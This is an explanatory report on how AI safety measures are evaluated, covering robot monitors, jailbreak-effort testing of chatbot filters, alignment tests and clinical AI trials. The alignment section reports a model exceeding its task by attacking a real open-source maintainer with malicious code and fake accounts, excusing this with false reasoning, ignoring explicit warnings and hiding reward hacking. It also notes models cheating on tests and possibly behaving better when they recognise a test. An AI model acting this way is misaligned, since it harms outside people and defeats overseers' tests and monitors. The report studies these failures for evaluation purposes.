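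In one setting, 66 runs failed. Only 14 of these had a checkpoint from which the robot was likely enough to succeed by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use the manoeuvre. In the median run of these 34, the last such checkpoint came at step 64. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, on average at step 133, long after most of these chances had passed.

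That monitor detected 88 percent of failures, but stopping and resetting the robot at each alarm cost more than never intervening. Ending a failing run early saved about 9 percent of the cost of a reset. A false alarm cost about 1.2 times as much as a reset, because the robot had to repeat a task that it would have completed. Since 14 percent of runs failed, the monitor would have reduced the total cost only if it had raised false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of successful runs. It raised them on 7 percent, although the researchers had aimed for 5 percent when they set the threshold on other data.

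Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then compared several monitors by five common measures of detection and timing. These measures favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts, but none of 15 comparisons by cost showed an improvement over never intervening. The results differed partly because every failed run had reached the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers looked only at an early part of each run, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

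The main loss in these cases is time, so the 1 percent limit does not apply to a monitor that protects people. The monitor in the opening example catches 9 misses but causes 500 needless stops, which is worthwhile if missing a worker is at least 56 times as bad as stopping the arm needlessly, and almost everyone would agree that it is. The lesson about timing still applies, because an alarm 0.6 seconds after a worker enters is correct but too late for an arm that must receive its stop command within 0.5 seconds.

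Experiments with language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, show a similar gap between predicting failures and preventing them. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that even predicting failures perfectly would improve results by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting an agent can derail work that was going well. A monitor can also get a high AUROC by identifying difficult tasks, without detecting any error in a particular attempt. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) and *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compare successful and failed attempts at the same task.

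The most direct test of a monitor is to replay dangerous situations and let its alarm trigger a response. In *Dual Stress* (2026), researchers re-ran 85 simulated collision scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm, which prevented all but three collisions. They had not yet run the matching control, in which the same braking starts at times without an alarm. Without it, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the monitor's timing, since braking at random moments might also prevent many collisions.

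Measuring the rate of false alarms also requires a large sample. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) raised none in 100 normal driving scenarios, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as 3.6 percent. In the robot cell, that rate would mean a needless stop about every three hours. Evidence from real use is even scarcer. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and related controls, and found that many proposed designs or prototypes but fewer evaluated them in realistic operation.

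### When the detector and the monitor fail together

Engineers cannot simply multiply the detector's miss rate by the monitor's, because the same conditions are often hard for both. In the opening example, suppose that one entry in 100 takes place in poor light:

| Lighting | Entries | Workers the detector misses | Share of errors the monitor overlooks | Misses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9,900 | 1 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
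| Poor | 100 | 9 | 55% | 5 |

If engineers spread artificial errors evenly over all entries, 99 percent of them fall in good light and the monitor catches 90 percent overall. The detector's real misses occur mostly in poor light, so the monitor catches only half of them. In general, if d is the detector's probability of missing a worker in a given kind of entry and m is the monitor's probability of overlooking that miss, then

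P(both fail) = average of d × average of m + covariance of d and m.

The covariance is positive when both tend to fail on the same kinds of entry. Here the product of their average failure rates is 1 in 10,000, but they fail together on about 5 in 10,000 entries.

In Dario and colleagues' experiment, adding strong noise to the runway images raised the share with errors from 20 to 82 percent. The monitor of network features should have raised more alarms, but the share of errors it caught fell from 20 to 6 percent because the noise also disturbed the features. The monitor of image properties caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. The operating-domain check could not detect the noise because it relied on position and attitude data, which the noise did not affect. A separate sensor therefore helps only if it responds to whatever causes the model's errors.

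To measure how much the monitor's failures depend on the detector's, testers run both components on the same entries, keep only the detector's real misses and count how many the monitor catches. Kläs and colleagues' stop-sign example assumes such a test, in which the monitor catches 85 of 200 misses. With only 10 misses, even catching 9 lets testers claim with 95 percent confidence only that the monitor catches at least 61 percent. To claim at least 90 percent with the same confidence, they need at least 29 independent misses, and the monitor must catch all 29 if they use that minimum.

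A detector that misses one entry in 1,000 produces 29 misses in about 29,000 entries. One that misses one in a million needs about 29 million entries to produce as many, so a better detector makes its monitor harder to measure. Testers can collect misses faster with importance sampling, but the weights depend on how often the detector misses someone in each condition during normal use. In the table above, a sample with equal numbers of misses from good and poor light would suggest that the monitor catches 68 percent of misses, when it actually catches half. Testers also have to repeat the measurement after retraining the detector, because the new version makes different errors.

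### What a sound argument has to assume

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) examines what an engineer must assume to prove that a runtime safety measure works. Its example is a car's pedestrian detector that draws a box around each person. If the box is too small, the car may treat the space just outside the box as free and hit the pedestrian. The safety measure enlarges every box by the largest width and height factors that any training image required, which are 1.9 and 1.2 in the paper's illustration.

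The claim is that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian anywhere in the operating domain. Cheng and colleagues began with two premises:

- E1: Whatever holds for all training images also holds throughout the operating domain.
- E2: In every training image, the enlarged box covers the box that a person drew as the label.

When they translated the argument into formal logic and checked it with a theorem-proving program, the claim did not follow. They had to add two more premises:

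- E3: In every training image, the label covers the actual pedestrian.
- E4: If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

E4 is plain geometry, but E3 is a factual assumption that can be false. If a labeller left out an outstretched arm, the enlarged box might cover the label and still leave the arm outside. An engineer who is certain of E1 and E2 might report 100 percent confidence in the claim, although the claim does not follow without E3. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat any figure that combines confidence in separate premises as an upper limit on confidence in the claim.

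Cheng and colleagues chose E1 to keep the example simple, but it is much stronger than any claim a developer could establish. A realistic version would include how often the claim may fail on new images, and would depend on representative data. The measure also doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, because there is no box to enlarge.

Test results support the claim that a robot arm's monitor prevents 90 percent of its detector's dangerous misses only if the misses in the test are representative of those in use, the monitor caught enough of them to support that figure, the testers labelled them correctly, and every alarm stops the arm in time. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for such arguments, in which separate guards watch the surroundings, the system's health and its behaviour. The templates include a claim that justifies combining the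 guards. A reviewer could ask for evidence for this claim in the form of the measured share of the detector's misses that the guards catch together.

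## Tests of safeguards and alignment training in general-purpose models

A robot cell's monitor has to catch accidental errors. People also deliberately look for errors in a chatbot's filter, which changes what a test can measure.

Suppose a filter misses one in 100,000 randomly worded dangerous requests. Someone who asks once has almost no chance of getting an answer, but someone who uses software to submit 100,000 different wordings has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one, even without learning anything from the refusals. A skilled attacker does learn from them. Attackers can also share a jailbreak that works, and the filter then misses nearly every request from people who use it. The rate of one in 100,000 is therefore correct for the random sample but of little use for estimating the risk.

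Evaluators therefore measure how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. They focus most on *universal jailbreaks*, which work for most dangerous questions on a topic, because someone who wants to build a weapon needs answers to many questions.

### Setting up the attack

Before the test starts, evaluators have to decide how skilled the attackers are, how long they have, what access they get and what they can earn.

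The testers should be at least as skilled as the people named in the safety claim. Novices are a poor choice even for a claim about novices, because a real novice can copy a jailbreak that an expert has published. A study should report the hours per person as well as the total, because one team that works for 1,000 hours can build on what it learns more than a hundred people who try for ten hours each.

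Testers' access includes how the developer responds when the filter catches an attack. If the developer suspends real attackers' accounts but exempts testers, the test is stricter than real conditions. It is more lenient if testers get a week and criminals will have a year. The reward offered to testers also matters, because they may fail to get past the filter only because they lost interest.

The study also needs to define a successful jailbreak. A sensible definition compares the answer obtained through the jailbreak with the answer an unguarded model would give, since a model can produce instructions that sound dangerous but are wrong. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which dishonest answers from models fooled every jailbreak monitor that relied on the output. Finally, evaluators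 have to use the same settings to measure false alarms, which for a chatbot are refusals of harmless requests.

### Hours, successes and false refusals

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of learned filters that Anthropic built to block questions about weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. A later version refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the model without filters and used 24 percent more computing. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent.

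Anthropic then held a public contest in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total, and four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

If every hour of attack has the same chance of success, the zero-failure rule implies that 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak give roughly 95 percent confidence that attackers find fewer than one per 1,000 hours. A thousand hostile people who each spend ten hours a year could still find up to ten a year. The assumption of a constant chance also favors the developer, because participants in the first test spent only about 16 hours each on average, and a patient expert may be far more productive in the hundredth hour than in the first.

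The rate of false refusals has since fallen. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that a newer Anthropic system refuses 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. Testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much effort it takes to jailbreak several developers' models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model, and more than seven hours in the later one. Despite this large improvement, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Two months after the report, its researchers introduced an automated technique that generates them "against the best defended systems", according to *Updates on AISI's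 work*. Such a tool can replace hours of expert work with computing time, so a measurement of effort is valid only for the attack methods known at the time of the test.

### From effort to an estimate of risk

AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025) sets out a step-by-step procedure for such evaluations. The developer first states whom its safeguards must stop, from doing what, and under which assumptions. For a chatbot, the requirement might be that people without specialist training need more than 50 hours to get detailed answers to most of a fixed list of questions. The developer then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan together are enough.

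Whether 50 hours is enough depends on how many people would keep trying for that long. AISI published an example safety case for this step in May 2025, which it introduces in UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. A hypothetical developer has testers estimate the effort needed to evade its safeguards, then enters the estimate into a model of how many would-be attackers that effort deters. A much simplified version is

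extra attacks per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × share of attackers who get past the safeguard.

N is the number of people who seriously try, p₀ their chance of success without the chatbot, and p₁ their chance with its full help. Suppose 1,000 people try each year and the chatbot's help raises their chance from 0.1 to 1 percent. Without a safeguard, the chatbot would cause an average of nine extra attacks a year. If defeating the safeguard takes ten hours and only 5 percent of attackers would persist that long, the average falls to 0.45 extra attacks a year.

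Suppose someone posts a working jailbreak online and the developer takes two weeks to block it. Every attacker gets through during those two weeks, and the yearly figure rises to 0.78. If the safeguard had taken 100 hours to defeat, and only 0.5 percent of attackers would persist that long, the figure with the same jailbreak posted would still be 0.39. The tenfold increase in effort only halves the risk in this example, because most of the remaining risk comes from the posted jailbreak. A regulator should therefore ask how quickly the developer responds, as well as how many hours testers needed to defeat the safeguard.

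Hardly any data exist on the number of attackers or their persistence, so these are the risk model's weak inputs. Persistent attackers are probably also better than average at the rest of the task, so multiplying by the average chance of success understates the risk. The model is more useful for comparing safeguards than for proving that a risk is below a limit.

### Testing what a model tends to do

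Filters and refusals are meant to stop people from misusing a model, while *alignment* concerns the model's own conduct. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines it as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it has been given. Developers train models for this, and the resulting safety claim is about a tendency, namely that the model will not do something forbidden when it has the opportunity.

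UK AISI considers safeguards and alignment much harder to test than ability. One success proves that a model can do something, but a refusal shows only that the model refused in that situation, which it may have treated as a test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may mention this recognition in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. If it doesn't, researchers can look for signs of it only in the network's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) presents *evaluation invariance* as the desired alternative, meaning that the model behaves the same whether or not it treats the situation as a test.

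The threat to external validity is easy to express as a formula. If a model recognises a share a of the tests, misbehaves at rate t when it does and at rate r when it does not, then

measured rate = a × t + (1 − a) × r.

If a model recognises 90 percent of tests, never misbehaves in those and misbehaves in 10 percent of the others, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1 percent. In real use, where there are no tests to recognise, the rate could be 10 percent. More tests of the same kind would make the 1 percent estimate more precise without correcting it.

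Anthropic looks for this effect with tools that examine the network's internal activity. In 43 percent of audit transcripts for its model Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema objects, the company gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without t and r, a reader cannot correct the measured rate.

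### The replay dispute

In July 2026 this problem became central to the analysis of a real incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given several models a *capture-the-flag* challenge, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Across 122 runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

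In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the challenge. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting the code. In its reasoning, it described the real people it was targeting as simulated characters.

AISI and Anthropic each investigated, shared their findings along the way and published separate reports on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's method. In long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers went back to just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model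 continue for up to 50 turns while another program imitated the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. A questionnaire about right and wrong would have made the model look much better than its behavior justified.

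Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often cited evidence that proved nothing when it claimed that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such files. All the invalid arguments they identified favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm it.

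To find out whether the behaviour was a one-off, they built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason written when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
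| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different implications. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles, so it might attack where they are weaker. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for stopping.

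Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, and Anthropic found the same in its own replays. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of those replays and the newer models in 0 to 13 percent. Anthropic doubts that awareness of being tested explains the difference. AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment, because the newer models also wrote far more often that they might be in a test of alignment.

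Suppose a newer model never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. By the formula above, awareness alone could explain the drop from 83 to 13 percent only if the model recognised 84 percent of the replays. It could explain the drop from 60 to 0.3 percent in AISI's scenarios only if Mythos 5.1 recognised 99.5 percent of them. That is a demanding condition, which gives Anthropic's view some support.

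AISI's caution is still justified, because nobody can tell from what a model writes how aware it is of being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in 2 percent of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers identified one. The question may have given the model the idea, or the model may already have had it without writing it down. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to raise or lower awareness in the same model, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the attack rate changes. Both organisations also had something at stake, since Anthropic sells the newer models and AISI had connected the tested models to the internet.

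A model can also treat its surroundings as simulated without treating the exercise as a test of its alignment. This *simulation awareness* could push the result in the other direction, since a model may do things in a simulation that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, because Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated in the July incident although they were real people, and because some models write that they are in a simulation even in ordinary use.

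### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer that cannot fully trust its behavioural tests needs other support for its claim. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that misalignment in its models is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It claims that severe, undetected misalignment present in all situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

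METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

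METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but requested no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more to a regulator than the agreement itself. A claim that depends on limited capability weakens as models become more capable, even if nothing else changes, so Anthropic's next risk report will need better evidence about alignment or safeguards to support the same conclusion.

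### When training removes the evidence

Much of the evidence in the replay dispute came from the models' chains of thought. These are useful as evidence only while they reflect what drives a model's behaviour, and training can change whether they do.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, such as gaming a task's grading instead of doing the task, was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An assessor who read only the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

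When a safety claim relies on a model's chains of thought, the reviewer should therefore ask whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the content of that reasoning. A developer's policy is not a sufficient answer, because in Google's case the penalty reached the reasoning by mistake. The developer should be able to show from its training records that no reward or penalty reached the reasoning, and should compare the model's reasoning with its actions.

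### What a benchmark score measures

Developers also report scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A difference between scores has *statistical validity* if it is larger than chance would produce. A score has *construct validity* if the test measures the quality it is named for, such as harmlessness.

AISI observed no attacks by Opus 5.5 in repeated runs of 100 scenarios, but runs of the same scenario resemble each other. If they are so similar that each scenario counts as only one independent test, the true attack rate in situations of this kind could be almost 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

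*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16 percent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. If a jailbreak works in 1 percent of tries, a study that allows one try per question reports a success rate of 1 percent, and one that allows 100 independent tries reports 63 percent. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research showing that reported differences between systems often come more from such choices than from the quality of the attacks.

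A test lacks construct validity when a model can score well without having the property the test is meant to measure. For example, a model that refuses every request gets full marks on a test that contains only harmful requests. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability, and a model that cheats can pass without having the skill being tested. AISI's 100 scenarios also measure something narrower than alignment, because they are all cybersecurity challenges. Järviniemi and colleagues state that they have no evidence on how far the results carry over to other situations.

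### Errors of automated graders

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts by hand, so evaluators use other language models to grade them. A grader's errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. If s is the share of real attacks that the grader recognises and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

A grader might recognise 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless runs. It would flag about 54 percent of runs from a model that attacks in 60 percent of them, which is close enough for most purposes. But it would flag about 1.3 percent of runs from a model that attacks in 0.3 percent, more than four times the true rate, and almost four in five of the flagged runs would be harmless.

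Evaluators can solve the equation for the true rate, but only if they know f very precisely. If people check a sample and estimate f at 1.2 percent when it is really 1 percent, the corrected rate is 0.08 percent instead of 0.3 percent. For rare behaviour, it is usually better to have people read every flagged run, plus a random sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how many attacks the grader missed.

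Graders may also share a weakness with the model they grade. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic concluded its own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified. A test with obvious misconduct would not have revealed this gap. AISI also relied on a language model, Anthropic's Opus 5, to run all of its simulated scenarios. Repeating some of them with another developer's model would show whether the choice of model affected the results.

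An automated search can also fail by missing relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests, and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, staff preparing material for METR found a set of transcripts that the AI-run search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, although Claude would not have reviewed any incident that the first stage missed.

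### A proposal for reproducible safety claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. For example, a developer may state that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, without publishing the test procedure or the limit used. The researchers want NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, to require a *claim inventory* with every paper that makes consequential safety claims. The inventory would list each claim, its scope, the material needed to check it and any uncertainty that remains because access is restricted.

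How strong a claim authors may make would depend on how much they disclose. If they publish the prompts, code, scoring rules and exact model version, they can make the claim in full. If publication would be dangerous, they can show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors and make a strong but qualified claim. If they cannot show it even in confidence, they may mention the result as context, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

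The last rule is the most useful for regulators, who could use it for any application. It has limited reach at a conference, because developers publish most release decisions in their own reports and do not need a conference to accept them. The proposal prefers openness, but once a test is fully published, it can end up in training data, and later models may recognise it more easily. Confidential review will therefore often be better for alignment tests, even when their content is harmless.

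Researchers at AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why the newer models behaved better, even though both groups had worked with unredacted transcripts of the July incident.

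## Clinical trials and records from deployed systems

In a laboratory test, a program that detects diabetic eye disease found 97 percent of the patients who had it. When ordinary clinic staff used an almost identical version, it found 87 percent, so the share it missed rose about fourfold. Trials and field records can reveal such gaps because they reflect how people, equipment and routines affect a system's results in use.

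| Design | What researchers do | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective accuracy study | Fix the system and the pass marks, then enrol new patients and compare its answers with a better test | How often is it right in its intended setting? | Whether anyone's health improves |
| Randomised trial | Assign people by lot to care with or without the system and follow both groups | Do people fare better because of it? | Whether this holds elsewhere or for the next version |
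| External validation | Run the finished system at institutions that did not develop it | Does it work as well as the developer reported? | Whether its alarms help anyone |
| Field comparison | Divide harmful events by the amount of use and compare the rate with that of people doing the same task | Is it safer in operation than what it replaces? | Whether both faced the same conditions |

### The trial behind the first autonomous diagnosis

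Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The program IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and tells clinic staff whether the patient needs a specialist, without a doctor checking the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the main study behind the program's approval.

A 2017 trial of a program that looks for eye disease in photographs enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at 10 primary care practices in the United States. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the program's pictures after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes and a scan of the retina, which expert readers graded without knowing the program's answer. In the laboratory test, experts had graded the same photographs that the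 program received, so they could not have noticed disease outside the frame.

The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and denied the company access to both the software and the results until the data were final. Of the 892 people who completed all procedures, 819 had usable results. The program detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease. Its estimated *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it detects, was 87.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2). Its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, was 90.7 percent (88.3 to 92.7). In 2018 the program became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

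Abràmoff and colleagues had agreed on two sets of thresholds beforehand. The goals were 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity, but the statistical test only had to rule out values of 75 and 77.5 percent. Specificity comfortably exceeded both of its thresholds. Estimated sensitivity was above 85 percent, but its interval extends below that, so the trial does not establish with 95 percent confidence that the true value exceeds the goal.

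The experts had no complete grading for 40 people, and if the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent. The program could not get good enough photographs of another 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. A clinic therefore has to refer patients whose photographs are unusable rather than treat them as free of the disease.

The researchers recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases. Among the other participants with usable results, 97 of 500 had the disease. At that rate, about one in 30 patients whom the program clears would still have it. Most of these would not be in immediate danger, because the program found 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. The program may also be better than the examination it replaces, since eye specialists in earlier studies found between 33 and 73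 percent of cases by the same grading standard. But this trial did not test specialists on the same patients, and it did not measure whether anyone kept their sight, which also depends on patients going to the appointments they are referred to.

### A randomised trial that followed patients

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening comes closer to measuring harm. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is normal in the Swedish programme, or with AI support. In the AI group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

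With random assignment, any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance, including differences that nobody recorded. The trial also tests the whole process of radiologists working with the AI, including any tendency to rely on it too much.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main outcome in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Counting these is better than counting the cancers that screening finds, because a programme can raise the second number by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble.

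There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided to call AI support *non-inferior*, or not meaningfully worse, if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent. The confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result narrowly met that standard. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, although ecancer, a medical news site, reported a 12 percent reduction. There were only about 82 cases with AI support and 93 without. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true reduction of 12 percent.

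Other results favoured the AI. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without, a difference that chance would not easily explain, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the group without AI. In an earlier analysis, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do with AI.

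The AI group therefore had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 1.2 would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. The expert panel behind the summary considers the benefit real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Comparing deaths between the groups would test the benefit more directly but take much longer.

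Evidence from randomised trials is rare even in breast screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviewed work from 2015 to 2025 and found that only one randomised trial had demonstrated increased detection, in one country and with one AI system. AI systems working alone had an average AUROC of about 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The review's statistical model predicts an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.96 in a new setting, so the review recommends validating AI in each screening programme.

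### The Epic sepsis model outside its developer's tests

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that warns staff about patients at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in outside validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

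Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest three reasons why the model did worse in outside tests than in its developer's. It used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. The developer also tested it against outcome labels that did not follow clinical criteria, and the model may not have generalised well to other hospitals.

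Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one scored the same patients in the background. The old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. The new version did about as well on this measure as Epic had reported (0.83 to 0.86).

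The alarms were less impressive. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60 percent of sepsis patients before they met the criteria for sepsis:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis patients left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
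| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital in Michigan that copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35 would catch fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. A higher AUROC did not always mean more useful alarms. Oregon had a lower AUROC than MetroHealth, but a larger share of its flagged patients developed sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

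The last column contains patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage, so the researchers left these patients out. If they count as misses, the model found only 42 percent of sepsis patients in Michigan. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours, staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts, depending on the site.

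Live alerts can also influence the outcome used to judge them. This study's definition of sepsis depends partly on whether a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts both orders makes the patient more likely to count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one, years after the first poor validations.

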